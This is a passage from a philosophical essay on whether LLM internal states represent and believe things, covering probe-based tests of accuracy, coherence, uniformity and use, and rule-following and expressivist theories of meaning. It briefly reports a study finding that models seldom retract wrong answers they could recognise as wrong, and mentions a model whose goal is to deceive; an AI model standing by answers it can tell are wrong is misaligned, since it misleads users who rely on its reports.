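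Wentworth and Petersen wanted interpretability researchers to have an account of error, and Harding describes an experiment that can find errors. The experiment improves on looking at correlations because it connects an error to something the network does. It also rules out the view that a state represents whatever activates it, because on that view there would be no error to correct.

### Whose error is it?

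In this third test, the experimenter supplies the true label, in this case that "waltzes" is a noun, and decides what counts as a better output. Harding accepts this. She says that her notion of representation is relative to a task, and that she stipulates the task to avoid the question of how a network's states could be about the world independently of our interpretation.

Harding's test can give different results for the same network and the same intervention, depending on the task. The model discussed earlier had learned from its training text to favour "three seconds" as the length of a goldfish's memory. Suppose a researcher changes its activations so that the probes indicate "months", and the model then favours "months". If the task is to tell the truth, the output has improved, so by Harding's test the original state misrepresented goldfish. The test finds no misrepresentation if the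 task is to predict the text, because the change has made the output worse.

An obvious response is to judge outputs by the task the network was trained for, so that the standard depends on the network's history rather than on what the experimenter wants. This works quite well for BERT, because Harding supposes that it had been trained further on sentences labeled for grammaticality. The mistake about "waltzes" led to a failure by the standard used in that training, and in that sense it was the network's own error, although people wrote the labels. The right standard for a chatbot is less clear. Harding points out that modern models go through several stages of training with different objectives, and that people often want to explain how these models perform tasks they were never trained for.

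The test also doesn't distinguish between all the contents a state might have. Suppose a cow at night activates the horse state. If the state means "horse", this is an error, and the researcher can correct it so that the network sorts horses from cows better. If the state means "horse or cow at night", the activation was accurate, though the state could still misrepresent a cow that activated it by day. Both contents allow for error, and the network may use the information about both. The improvement supports "horse" only if sorting horses from cows is the relevant task, and the experiment alone can't establish that.

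*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions much like Harding's first two but rejects the third. Harding wanted misrepresentation to explain failure, as representation explains success. But a mostly inaccurate representation can also lead to success, as a nervous rabbit's alarm does, so inaccuracy alone doesn't explain failure. That seems a good reason not to require researchers to find errors before saying that a state represents something. But it isn't a reason to think that the state could never be wrong, even if its mistakes never affected the network's output.

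## What makes a decoded state a belief, and are the tests normative?

A state can meet all three of Harding's conditions without being a belief. A language model continuing a story that places Paris in Spain may represent Paris as being in Spain, use that representation to write the next line, and sometimes get the story wrong, without believing that Paris is there. So a researcher who has decoded a content from a model's activations needs a further test of whether the model believes it.

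*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for belief. The two philosophers had earlier found that early truth probes failed on negated sentences, and they now argue that those probes failed because each method relied on a single criterion. They hope to find an internal state that marks a sentence as true or false, or as more or less probable, and that helps determine the model's output. For each criterion taken alone, the last column of this table gives something other than belief that might meet it.

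| Criterion | What it requires | What else might meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right on questions where we expect the model to have true beliefs | A state that tracks what is true and easy to check online |
| Coherence | The state fits together across negations, combinations and rewordings | A state that tracks what is true in some imaginary world |
| Uniformity | The same way of decoding the state works for every subject | A state that detects the word "not" |
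| Use | The model uses the state as it would use a belief | An assumption the model makes for one conversation |

All four criteria can be met to varying degrees. People's beliefs are not perfectly accurate or coherent either, and Herrmann and Levinstein think that the more fully a state meets the criteria, the more helpful it is to treat it as a belief. The state should play the role of a belief inside the model, and treating it as a belief should be useful to us. A state that played this role but that nobody could find or interpret would not qualify. We should therefore ask whether each criterion concerns the model or the people studying it, and whether it implies anything about what either ought to do.

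Herrmann and Levinstein look inside models because they doubt that behaviour will reveal much. To find out whether a person thinks rain is more likely than snow, we can let her choose between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows. A language model can't receive the dollar and may not want it. But behaviour may reveal more than Herrmann and Levinstein expected. Smolin and Wilder later asked models about hypothetical bets, and the strongest models' answers fitted their stated probabilities well.

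### Expecting a model to be right

Accuracy is required because true beliefs should explain part of a model's success. If a state were often wrong, and its errors didn't affect how well the model did anything, we would gain nothing by calling it a belief.

Herrmann and Levinstein require a probe to be accurate only on settled facts that the model has had every chance to learn. Someone learning to interpret a foreign speaker similarly begins with whether it is raining or whether there are chairs in the room, and leaves monetary policy for later. Researchers therefore can't test a probe on "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", although claims like that are the ones on which we would most like to know a model's view. Accuracy on settled facts isn't enough by itself, because those facts are also accepted by scientists and easy to look up, and a probe could be tracking either of those properties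 instead of truth.

Of the four criteria, accuracy looks most like a norm. Herrmann and Levinstein propose testing it on questions where we are confident that the model "will or should have true beliefs", given its training data. But "should" often only expresses a prediction, as when we say that a train that left on time should be here by noon. "Expect" can likewise express a prediction, as when a forecaster expects rain, or a requirement, as when a teacher expects her pupils to do their homework.

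In tests of a probe, truth serves as a guide to what the model probably believes rather than as a norm for the model. Suppose developers have trained a model on texts altered throughout to place Paris in Spain. If accuracy were a norm for the model, the model ought still to believe that Paris is in France. But a researcher checking a probe would expect the probe to indicate Spain, and she would trust it less if it indicated France. Herrmann and Levinstein allow for such cases in their footnotes, saying that researchers might sometimes test a probe on questions where they have strong reason to suspect false beliefs, and that for models trained on specially made texts it might be better to ask whether the beliefs are reasonable.

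A normativist can reply that the researcher expects "Spain" only because a reasonable reader of those texts would conclude that Paris is in Spain, and that "reasonable" is a normative word. Lewis's version of charity is explicitly normative in this way, since it tells us to ascribe even the errors that we would have made, or should have made, with the same evidence and training. Herrmann and Levinstein thought that requiring reasonableness instead of truth might be more appealing philosophically, because we control all of a model's input and could deceive it as thoroughly as Descartes's demon. They rejected this requirement because it is harder to test and because true beliefs, not merely reasonable ones, lead to success.

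The reply has some merit, because choosing the test questions does require a view about what a model would learn from its texts. But that view can be a prediction about learning. A model that has to continue thousands of texts about trains to Paris will do better if one of its states tracks the location those texts give for Paris. We can therefore expect such a state without assuming that the model would be at fault if it lacked one.

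It also shows that truth leads to success only where training rewards it, and training on the goldfish sentences didn't. Requiring accuracy is therefore sensible for settled facts about cities, but would be a mistake for popular misconceptions.

A state that is often wrong can still look very like a belief. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) found that models seldom retracted their own incorrect answers, even when they had the knowledge needed to recognize the mistake. Probes suggested that the models tended to represent the answers they stood by as correct and the answers they retracted as incorrect, whether or not they were. Steering the models along the probed direction changed whether they retracted. The state would do badly on accuracy for these answers, but its errors make it seem more like a belief, because people who stand by a wrong answer usually believe it.

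The natural way to combine these points, which Herrmann and Levinstein recommend, is to identify the state by its accuracy on easy questions and then allow it to be wrong about harder ones. They also think this makes Harding's misrepresentation condition unnecessary for belief, since a state that tags sentences as true can tag a false one as true.

### Fitting together

If a probe indicates that a model strongly believes that Paris is in France, it should also indicate that the model strongly disbelieves that Paris is not in France. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same result as "The dog is to the left of the cup". And if the probe works for "Paris is in France" and for "Proust was a French author", it should work for the two joined by "and". Researchers can check all this without knowing which sentences are true. For example, the probe should indicate that the model believes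 the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, although nobody knows which it is.

Part of the case for coherence is about measurement. A thermometer whose reading changed when someone turned it upside down would be a bad one, whatever the temperature. If a probe gives different results for two wordings of the same claim, the fault may lie in the probe or in the model, and we can't tell which from the coherence criterion alone.

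Herrmann and Levinstein also appeal to theories of rational belief, according to which degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. As with interpretationism, one can treat this ideal as a description and compare models with it, without demanding that they meet it. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) made this comparison for 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*.

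Their probes sorted sentences into true, false and neither. For the third class they used sentences about things that don't exist, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". They counted the model as believing a sentence if the probe's most probable class was "true", disbelieving it if the class was "false", and suspending belief if it was "neither". Older probes had no class for suspended belief, so they had to treat a model with no opinion as half believing something.

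Dies and colleagues also probed sentences of the form "Given *x*, *P*". In the logic they adopted, such a sentence is neither true nor false when *x* is false, and otherwise has the same status as *P*. It can therefore be true only if *P* is true, so its probability of being true can't be higher than *P*'s. If a probe gave 0.90 to "Oslo is in Norway" and 0.93 to "Given that Bergen is in Norway, Oslo is in Norway", the two numbers would be incoherent.

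In every model and subject Dies and colleagues looked at, no more than 0.21 per cent of the sentence pairs satisfied all four of these constraints exactly. But the numbers were usually close to coherent. Making them coherent typically took an adjustment of about 1.5 percentage points for sentences about cities, 5.2 for sentences about what drugs treat, and 6.2 for definitions of words.

It would be hard to regard these constraints as obligations, because what counts as coherent depends partly on how researchers decide to treat "given". On the more familiar definition of conditional probability, *P* can become more probable given *x*, as when a witness supports a suspect's story. The two definitions don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. Dies and colleagues acknowledge that another logic would have produced a related but different measure. This is harmless if coherence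 is a standard of measurement. But if the models had a duty to be coherent, we would have to ask which logic they had a duty to follow, and we couldn't learn that from the experiment.

Dies and colleagues wanted these numbers in order to measure how well a belief holds up beside a model's other beliefs. Suppose a model finds "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally probable, but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo is then more fragile. They define the stability of a belief *P* as

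γ(*P*) = (number of sentences *x* for which the probability of "Given *x*, *P*" stays above *t*) ÷ (number of sentences *x*)

Here *x* covers every other sentence on the same subject that the model doesn't disbelieve, and *t* is the lowest probability of truth the probe gives to any sentence it classes as believed. If a belief survived 176 of 200 such sentences, its stability would be 0.88. Average stability was typically 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for drugs and 0.74 for definitions.

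They then paired beliefs that were equally strong but differed in stability, and had an imaginary user challenge the model on each one three times. In each subject, support for the less stable beliefs moved more on average in 10 of the 12 models. But the effects were small, and the 95 per cent confidence interval included zero in 24 of the 36 combinations of model and subject.

Herrmann and Levinstein left open whether beliefs must also be stable over time. The later results suggest a useful way to measure something close to this, but they don't suggest that more stability is better. Dies and colleagues point out that a model that kept a false belief against all the evidence would be very stable. They call stability a descriptive property and advise against treating it as a score to maximise.

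### One state for every subject

Uniformity requires that the same decoding method work for beliefs about cities, numbers and job applicants. If a model used the same direction for cities and plants but reversed it for plants, decoding both would count as using two methods. Without uniformity, researchers could read a model's beliefs only about subjects on which they had already tested their probe, and they already know the answers there.

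The uniformity criterion is there to help observers. A model that stored its beliefs about cities and numbers in unrelated ways would not be doing anything wrong, and might know just as much. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement. They accept that a model that tracked the truth differently in each domain would in some sense have beliefs, though no single representation of them.

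They also say that what counts as uniform depends on the methods available. For example, truth may be easiest to decode in later layers when sentences are logically complicated. A researcher who could predict which layer to look at for each sentence could then use one method instead of several. On this view, a state could become more like a belief because someone had published a better method, without any change in the model. That is acceptable if "belief-like" means that it is useful for us to treat the state as a belief, but it can't be right about whether the model believes something. Nobody thinks that a person lacks beliefs about plants if her brain stores them differently from her beliefs about cities. Uniformity therefore seems to belong to an account of how to find beliefs rather than what they are.

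The evidence about uniformity is mixed, since some truth probes work across subjects and others don't. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) provides further evidence against uniformity. It found that the directions that separate right from wrong answers in different tasks are nearly at right angles.

### Doing a belief's work

Many states affect what a model does, so meeting the use requirement takes more than showing that steering a state changes the model's behavior. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a model advises someone going out in the rain whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. A researcher then moves its activations for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper because it gives some protection, she has evidence that the state was working as a belief about umbrellas.

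Tests like this are harder to design than Harding's tests of grammar, because a belief's effects depend on the rest of the system. A model whose goal is to inform people and one whose goal is to deceive them will both do better with true beliefs, but they will produce opposite statements.

Herrmann and Levinstein say that the model must use the state in a role "appropriate for belief". "Appropriate" only picks out a pattern of causes and effects here, though the word sounds normative. A state that failed this test would not be a belief, not even a defective one.

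Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against all four criteria. They trained simple linear probes on two kinds of activation. One was the residual stream, the running total that each layer of a model adds to. The other was the output of single attention heads, which are components that move information between the words of a text. They found that:

- large models were strongly sensitive to truth;
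- steering along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models did;
- coherence was moderate in all the models;
- training the probes on diverse data produced truth directions that were consistent across subjects.

The results were especially encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that the results fit some standard philosophical accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism, which identifies beliefs by the role they play in a system.

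Together, these results are better evidence for beliefs than any one of them alone. A state that only detected the word "not" would fail on accuracy, and a state that the model ignored would fail on use. But the uniformity result is weaker than it may look. Uniformity was meant to let researchers read a model's beliefs about new subjects. If a probe finds a common direction only after training on many subjects, we can be less confident about the next subject than if training on one had been enough. And a state that tracks what well-informed people accept could do well on all four criteria, because well-informed people are usually right and fairly consistent, and they have views about most subjects.

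### Naming the content

The criteria help researchers decide whether a model believes a given content, but the content itself comes from the sentence the researcher fed in. When a probe gives a high score to "Paris is in France", the researcher assumes that the model's belief, if it has one, is that Paris is in France.

This assumption matters for what the philosopher David Chalmers called propositional interpretability in 2025. Friedman and Duede describe this programme as explaining and predicting language models by ascribing ordinary attitudes to them, such as beliefs, desires and intentions. These attitudes are "propositional" because each has a proposition as its content. For example, a monitor attached to a hospital's model might print "believes that the patient is ill" and "wants her to have a blood test". To be correct, each line would have to name both the right attitude and the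 right proposition. If the state behind the first line was about what a typical doctor would say, that line would be wrong, even if the hospital seldom noticed.

The programme therefore needs a theory of content that allows for error and can distinguish propositions that are nearly always true together. Researchers usually pursue the programme by looking for states that carry information, affect behaviour, and have contents that can be true or false. This search assumes that something gives the states their contents, but it does not assume a particular theory of how. Using the monitor would not require a judgement about what the model ought to believe.

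Goldstein and Levinstein try to avoid choosing between theories by arguing that language models satisfy conditions taken from all the leading naturalistic ones. They say the models have states that carry information about the world, affect outputs, support roughly human patterns of reasoning, share the structure of things in the world, and exist because of a selection process. They cite Gurnee and Tegmark, who used simple probes to read the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations of Llama-2 models. For patterns of reasoning, they cite Musker and Pavlick, who asked GPT-4 whether various objects counted as, for example, mops. Its answers depended more on what the object was like and how someone used it than on why someone had made it, much as people's answers do.

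This strategy is good for showing that models represent something, because if a model meets every theory's conditions, we needn't know which theory is true. It is less good for showing what a model represents, because the theories can disagree about that, as they do about the frog. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that what exactly in the world models represent is still an interesting question, and that a robot vacuum cleaner might meet some of the conditions to some degree, though they think language models meet them much more fully.

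Representations aren't enough for beliefs, however. Goldstein and Levinstein say that on nearly every theory, beliefs and desires also involve dispositions to act. The crucial question is whether a model's outputs are stable enough that goals best explain them. They find the way models play games suggestive but the evidence inconclusive.

Friedman and Duede think that looking inside models will not settle whether a decoded state is a belief without much better evidence about behaviour. Their main example is Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it. To accept something is to treat it as settled for some practical purpose, whether or not one believes it. A doctor might treat a patient as infectious until the test results arrive, although she thinks the patient probably isn't. Her assumption fits with her other assumptions and guides what she does, and she could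 make a similar assumption about any subject. A similar state in a model could therefore do well on coherence, use and uniformity without being a belief, and if such assumptions were usually true, it would do well on accuracy too.

Belief differs from acceptance in how it changes. Suppose a doctor treats a patient as infectious because the disease is dangerous. If the disease were harmless, she would stop, but her confidence that the patient was infectious would stay the same. Only evidence should change that confidence. To tell belief from acceptance, then, we have to observe a system in many situations, varying the stakes and the evidence separately. Friedman and Duede doubt that ordinary probes can make this distinction, because the probes' training data only label sentences as true or false.

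They seem to be right that the usual data can't separate belief from acceptance, but this is a reason to combine probes with behavioural evidence rather than give up on probes. A researcher could vary the stakes and the evidence given to a model while reading its activations. If one state changed with the stakes and another only with the evidence, she would have found a difference that might not be visible in the model's behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein already require behavioural evidence as part of their use criterion, so the disagreement is mainly about how much is needed and in how many settings.

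### States that can't be false

Emotion-like states are a useful comparison because they also guide what a model does. *Functional Emotion Without Character* applies the four criteria to such states, including those that Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The evidence is strongest for use, since steering these states changes the model's behavior. But this doesn't show that they shape attention and memory as emotions do in people. There is some evidence of coherence, because the model represents similar emotions in similar ways. However, emotions don't entail one another, so it is unclear what would make them inconsistent. Nobody has yet established uniformity across subjects.

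The comparison between emotions and beliefs fails on accuracy. *Functional Emotion Without Character* argues that an emotion, unlike a belief, has no fact to be correct about. The closest equivalent is whether the emotion is appropriate to the situation, which the paper calls a normative question and not a factual one. We can check a belief about where Paris is against a map, but to judge whether someone's anger is appropriate, we need a view about what deserves anger.

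This claim applies to a state that works like the model's own anger, not to one that represents someone else as angry. The model that Sofroniew and colleagues studied tracks the emotions of different speakers, and if it represented a joking user as furious, it would be mistaken about her. Some philosophers would add that fear represents things as dangerous, so fear of a harmless spider is inaccurate much as a belief can be. If so, fear has a correctness condition too, but it may be harder to say how fear differs from a belief that the spider is dangerous.

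The contrast suggests that a correctness condition, not a norm, distinguishes belief from other states. But a correctness condition isn't sufficient, because a hope or supposition can have the same false content as a belief without being mistaken.

A normativist will say that the belief is mistaken because nobody ought to believe what is false. Another explanation is that the model relied on the state in giving real advice about umbrellas, and the advice got worse when the researcher made the state false. Suppose the model were instead helping someone write a story about a country where umbrellas dissolve in the rain. It would represent umbrellas as useless there, and a character who took a newspaper would be acting sensibly. That representation should not affect the model's advice outside the story. A belief isn't confined in this way, so a false belief about umbrellas can worsen anything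 the model does that depends on the truth about them.

"Worse" here means worse for keeping someone dry, which is a standard but not a duty. If the person wanted to get wet, a model with this information could use the same true belief to advise her to leave the umbrella at home.

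## Could the norm lie in following rules, or in the act of ascribing a content?

A piece of carved wood is a bishop only because of the rules of chess. Some philosophers think that words and thoughts get their contents from rules in a similar way. If they are right, it hardly matters that nobody has managed to derive an "ought" from a state's being correct or incorrect, because the "oughts" come before the content and produce it.

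The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this idea to Wittgenstein, who wrote in the middle of his career that without its rules a word "has as yet no meaning". A rule that "horse" is to be used for horses and nothing else divides all possible uses of the word into those that comply and those that don't. If the uses that comply are the correct ones, the word has a correctness condition. People can break a rule that is in force, so this theory allows for mistakes. In the earlier example, the network's horse state also responded to 20 cows at night. If a rule requires that state to be active only for horses, its responses to the cows are errors, however regular they are.

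But something has to put such a rule in force for a network. The rules of ice hockey apply to a player because he has agreed to play, and they still apply when he deliberately breaks one, which is why the referee can penalise him. A law applies even to citizens who have never heard of it. The horse network hasn't agreed to anything, so the law looks like the better model. But somebody has to make a law. If the developers decide that the state is to be active only for horses, they must already be able to think about horses, so they are only passing on a content that came from somewhere else. That may be enough for networks, but it can't explain content in general.

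### Following a rule and merely conforming to it

Most defenders of the theory say that speakers follow the rules for their words, which takes more than conforming to them. Someone who hates the taste of pork conforms to the Jewish rule against eating it, but she follows the rule only if it is part of her reason for not eating pork. Following the rule therefore seems to require accepting it or intending to comply with it.

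Glüer and Wikforss argue in *Against Content Normativity* (2009) that explaining content by rule-following leads to a "dilemma of regress and idleness". Suppose a person's thoughts get their contents from rules she follows. To follow the rule for her concept of a horse, she has to accept it, and accepting it is a thought with a content. That content must come from a further rule, which she must also accept, and so on without end. The regress stops if she can follow a rule without having any thought about it, but then it is unclear what she is doing beyond behaving in a regular way. Quine had complained in the 1930s that if the rules of language are only implicit in how people behave, "rule" may be no more than an "idle label".

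A theory of word meaning alone could take the contents of thoughts for granted. People can think about horses, and they could use this ability to adopt a rule for the word "horse". Someone who wants to explain the contents of a network's internal states has no more basic contents to appeal to.

People do give language models rules, but a model's contents can't originate in written instructions. A user can type "Say 'horse' only if there is a horse in the picture", and this instruction will help cause the model's answers, much as accepting a rule helps cause what a person does. But the instruction has the right effect only because the model already processes the word "horse" in the right way. If that processing required another instruction, that instruction would require a third, and so on.

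Boghossian found a different regress, which starts even if we take the content of the rule for granted. Rules are general, so to apply one a person seems to need an inference: this word is for horses, that is a horse, so I should use the word. But inferring itself involves following rules, which she would also have to apply by inference. Alexander Miller replies that accepting a rule can cause someone to apply it without any inference, provided it does so "in the right kind of way". He needs the proviso because someone might be so anxious about the rule for "horse" that she blurts out the word when a horse appears. Her acceptance of the rule would then cause her to conform to it, but she wouldn't be following it. In their notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, Glüer and Wikforss doubt that anyone can describe the right kind of cause well enough to exclude every case like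 this.

*Rules Regresses* concludes that the situation is slightly more complicated than Glüer and Wikforss's dilemma suggests. Other defenders of rules say that a rule can be in force for all of a person's beliefs without guiding all of them. This would stop the regress, but it has the odd consequence that whenever a rule guides someone in forming one belief, there must be another belief or intention that a rule governs but could not have guided.

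Training offers a reasonable account of how a network could follow a rule that nobody has to think about while the network is learning. The result is more than a regularity because training reduced the departures from it. But this account explains the network's errors in the same way as the function theory, and the word "rule" adds nothing to that theory.

### The assistant who says "slab"

In *Meaning, Understanding and Normativity*, Ginsborg (2012) looks for something between a thought about a rule and a mere regularity. In her adaptation of an example from Wittgenstein, an assistant brings a slab when a builder shouts "Slab!" When the builder points to a stone under a tarpaulin, the assistant lifts the tarpaulin and says "slab", "block", "pillar" or "beam", and is nearly always right. We can learn from his words which stone is there, as we can learn from smoke that there is a fire. But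 an automaton or a man under hypnosis could do the same. Ginsborg thinks neither would mean anything by "slab", because neither would understand it.

On her account, an expression has a meaning for a speaker if and only if:

- the speaker is disposed to use it in a certain way, and
- the speaker is disposed to take those uses to be appropriate.

How the builder's assistant uses "slab" determines which meaning the word has, but whether it has any meaning at all depends on his taking those uses to be appropriate. When the builder shouts "slab", bringing one seems appropriate to the assistant, whereas an automaton has no such impression.

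The assistant doesn't need to know a rule for this. Ginsborg imagines a child who watches an adult putting green beads into a box and joins in. The child may not yet have the concept of green, but she takes it that a green bead belongs in the box and a blue one doesn't. Ginsborg calls the "ought" in such attitudes primitive. It doesn't give anyone a reason to speak, and it is not the same as truth. A response can also lack this kind of appropriateness without being a wrong answer, as when someone responds to the question "What is 68 + 57?" with a sneeze.

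This seems to avoid the dilemma. The assistant has no rule to interpret, so no regress begins, and his attitude is supposed to be a real difference between him and the automaton. But the attitude has its own content, roughly that this is appropriate to that, so Ginsborg accepts that her account is not fully naturalistic. It uses one very thin content to explain how words get rich contents, and anyone who wanted to explain all mental content would still have to explain where the thin one comes from.

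### What would a sense of appropriateness be in a network?

The horse network processes a photograph once, and nothing in it responds to the output, so it is hard to see what could count as its taking the output to be appropriate. A language model is a better candidate, because it processes its own earlier words when it generates the next one.

Suppose a language model does the assistant's job and gives "slab" a probability of 98 per cent when it receives a picture of a slab. This probability makes the model output "slab", so it is part of the model's disposition to use the word. It isn't a further attitude towards using the word, such as a sense that "slab" fits.

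The model may also correct itself. If it calls a block a slab and then outputs "Sorry, I meant block", this looks like recognition that the earlier word didn't fit. In a footnote, Ginsborg considers adding such self-correction to the assistant's behaviour. She thinks that if his simpler dispositions don't give his words a meaning, it is hard to see how more dispositions to produce and respond to utterances could. If she is right, almost nothing a chatbot could write would show that it meant anything.

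Researchers could look inside the model instead. Probes have suggested that when a model stands by an answer, it represents that answer as correct, which is closer to what Ginsborg has in mind. But such a state might only predict whether a user will object. Steering may not help decide between these readings, because Ginsborg denies that a speaker's sense of appropriateness guides her use of words. A researcher might therefore be looking for a state that determines whether "slab" means anything but doesn't affect which stones the model calls slabs.

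*Animal Normativity* (2019) raises similar questions about animals and compares Ginsborg's account with the conjecture that some creatures have simple "ought-thoughts", which represent how things should be or how one should act. Such thoughts would be easier to look for in a network, since a researcher could check whether the network represents both where a stone is and where it should be. But they would already be representations, so they couldn't explain how a network comes to have representations at all.

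Even if a researcher found the attitude Ginsborg describes, she would not have to endorse any "ought" herself. Ginsborg distinguishes what I express when I say that my own word "happy" ought to be applied to happy things from what I report when I say that the German word "happy" means happy. In the second case, I am describing how German speakers take their word. Similarly, a researcher who says that a network's state means horse is describing the network. On Ginsborg's account, she implies that the network takes certain responses to be appropriate, but this is a claim about the network and implies nothing about what she or anyone else ought to do.

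Miller raises several objections in *Rule-Following, Meaning, and Primitive Normativity* (2019). One is that Ginsborg doesn't properly answer Kripke's point that our dispositions are finite. Another is that her only reason for rejecting the idea that rules guide us is her assumption that anyone guided by a rule must first interpret it, which Wittgenstein had shown to be false. Miller also thinks we can't make sense of the assistant's attitude unless he already takes "slab" to have a meaning or to be subject to some standard. This last objection seems too quick, since the child with the beads is meant to have the attitude without any such standard in mind. But it is fair to ask what makes her attitude one of finding the bead appropriate rather than simply liking it there.

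Sultanescu's objection is more serious for networks. She points out that Kripke's sceptic makes two demands. A speaker must have some view of her own use, or her words will be arbitrary noises, but whether the use is correct must not depend on that view. Ginsborg's account meets the first demand but not the second. Ginsborg can say that someone who forgets to carry the 1 and answers 115 instead of 125 has made a mistake, because the answer isn't one that person is disposed to regard as appropriate. But she identifies the extension of a word with the uses to which the speaker is disposed. If a network is regularly disposed to call cows at night "horse", and somehow takes this to be appropriate every time, then cows at night belong to the extension and the network has made no mistake. This is the disjunction problem again, and adding an attitude of approval hasn't helped. Sultanescu tries to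 amend the account so that correctness is independent of the speaker's view, but she finds that the amended account no longer gives the speaker a view of the right kind.

### Planning to be a network

Perhaps the norm lies in the people who ascribe contents rather than in the network. Imagine two researchers, Nina and Oskar, who have studied the horse network. They agree about every activation, its causes and effects, the training history, and what the network would do with any photograph. But Nina says that the state means "horse", while Oskar says that it means "horse, or cow at night".

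G. E. Moore used a similar thought in 1903 to argue that "good" can't be defined in natural terms. If we define it as "pleasant", for example, we can still understand someone who agrees that a thing is pleasant but asks whether it is good. Nina and Oskar also seem to understand each other, although they have no facts left to disagree about. So perhaps "means" isn't just another word for some natural relation between the state and horses.

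Allan Gibbard developed a theory of this kind in a 2012 book. His slogan, quoted in the notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that "the concept of meaning is normative, whereas the property of meaning is natural". To take a parallel case about goodness, someone could hold that being good is nothing more than being pleasant, and still think that to call something good is to favour it, which is more than calling it pleasant. Similarly, it could be a natural fact that a state means horse, even though saying so does something other than report that fact.

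According to Gibbard, a normative claim expresses a plan. To think that I ought to leave now is to plan to leave in circumstances like mine. I can also plan for circumstances I will never be in, such as Caesar's at the Rubicon. If I say that a Frenchman's word "chien" means dog, I am planning which sentences to accept in his place. I plan to accept "C'est un chien" on the same evidence that would lead me to accept "That's a dog".

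The horse network doesn't accept sentences, but we can treat the state becoming active as something like accepting "That's a horse". A photograph of a cow at night might look exactly like one of a horse. Given only that photograph, Nina and Oskar would both plan for the state to become active. But Nina plans to withdraw the verdict if the animal turns out to be a cow, while Oskar plans to stand by it even then. So they disagree about how to respond to evidence that this network, which receives only photographs, may never get.

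Gibbard can say that we often make plans for cases that never arise. He also has an advantage over dispositional theories, because he doesn't have to predict what a larger network would do with the new evidence. But the plan must still be for being that particular network. A network that could take in a remark such as "That was a cow" would have very different parts, and Oskar could deny that it would still have the same state.

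### Criticisms of Gibbard

Critics have asked whether this makes meaning normative at all. Wikforss and Glüer point out that Gibbard doesn't accept normativism in their sense, since he thinks the property of meaning is natural. This matters for the argument against naturalism about networks, because on his view natural facts can suffice for content, even if analysing the word "means" can't show that they do. An engineer who found the right natural property of a network's state would have found what the state means, whatever her plans.

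The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also asks why we should think statements about meaning are prescriptions. One answer is that they settle questions the facts leave open, and Gibbard says something similar. But people disagree about whether the facts do leave them open. Function theorists, for instance, would say that the training history shows whether Nina or Oskar is right, at least in many cases.

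Reasoning raises another difficulty. A student who has no opinion on the dispute can say, "If the state means horse, the network made at least 20 errors." She isn't planning anything, but her conditional and Nina's claim together imply that the network made those errors. If the words "the state means horse" express a plan when Nina says them but not when the student does, it is not obvious why the inference works. Gibbard, who has long worked on this problem, roughly treats an inference as valid if nobody could consistently accept the premises, understood as constraints on both facts and plans, while denying the conclusion. That may well solve the logical problem, but it takes a lot of machinery to explain an inference that looks ordinary.

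Alex Byrne has questioned whether the "ought" is enough for meaning. Suppose people ought to apply "green" to all and only green things because their religion demands it. That wouldn't make "green" mean green. Similarly, a farmer might want an alarm to go off for any large animal on the road. The horse state ought then to respond to cows as well, but this isn't a reason to say that it means "large animal". Gibbard could answer that he is interested only in what to accept given the evidence, not in what a religion demands or a farmer wants. He would then have to distinguish evidence from other reasons without relying on what the sentences mean.

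Anandi Hattiangadi is sceptical about extending expressivism, the view that normative statements express plans or attitudes, to statements about meaning. She has argued more generally that defending normativity with arguments from Moore or Hume means accepting their controversial assumptions. One is that a person who judges that she ought to do something must be at least somewhat motivated to do it. Nina could type "horse" into a spreadsheet without being motivated to do anything. She may have a conditional plan that will never affect her, but we would need a reason to think so. Kripke presented the normativity of meaning as something any theory had to respect from the start, and it can't have that status if it depends on a disputed theory of moral motivation.

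Hattiangadi also thinks a related proposal leads to a regress if the prescriptions we make in saying what words mean are supposed to give the words their meanings. Gibbard avoids this regress because his theory is about what we do when we ascribe meanings. But a plan itself has content. If Nina plans to withdraw a verdict, something makes it a plan about horses, and on Gibbard's theory, saying that it's about horses expresses a further plan. He can accept this circle because he isn't trying to say what content consists in.

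### Keeping score

Robert Brandom's 1994 theory also explains belief through what people do when they ascribe it. He compares conversation to a game in which each player keeps score of what everyone is committed to. If Nina ascribes to a man the belief that an animal is a horse, she holds him to a commitment. He must also accept that it is a mammal, he can't say that it is a cow, and she can ask him for his reasons. If she calls his belief true, she takes on the same commitment herself, and if she calls it false, she rejects that commitment.

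This account explains error neatly. Nina holds the network to the claim that the animal is a horse, but she thinks it is a cow, so she records a mistake. Oskar holds the network only to the claim that the animal is either a horse or a cow at night, and he agrees with that, so he records a success. The sentence "The network takes that cow to be a horse" contains both sides of Nina's score. "Cow" is her own description of the animal, which the network need not accept, and "horse" is what she holds the network to.

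The horse network is a poor player, however, because it draws no conclusions from its output and nobody can ask it for reasons. Brandom says much the same about a parrot that has learned to call out "red" whenever it sees something red. A language model does better, because it will output that the animal is a mammal, give reasons, and retract a claim in response to an objection. A sceptic would ask whether it thereby has commitments or only produces the sentences of someone who has them.

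For Brandom, the answer depends on whether it is correct to hold the model to a commitment. He thinks that norms come from people treating things as correct, but people can do this when they shouldn't. So he says that a thing is correct if people would be correct to treat it as correct, and he accepts that it is "norms all the way down". Gideon Rosen and Hattiangadi object that this doesn't explain how people's practices produce a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the regress may be harmless if Brandom, like an expressivist, is only describing what we do when we talk about norms. But then he could tell Nina and Oskar which of them is keeping the right score only by keeping a score of his own.

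### Does every factual claim rest on an "ought"?

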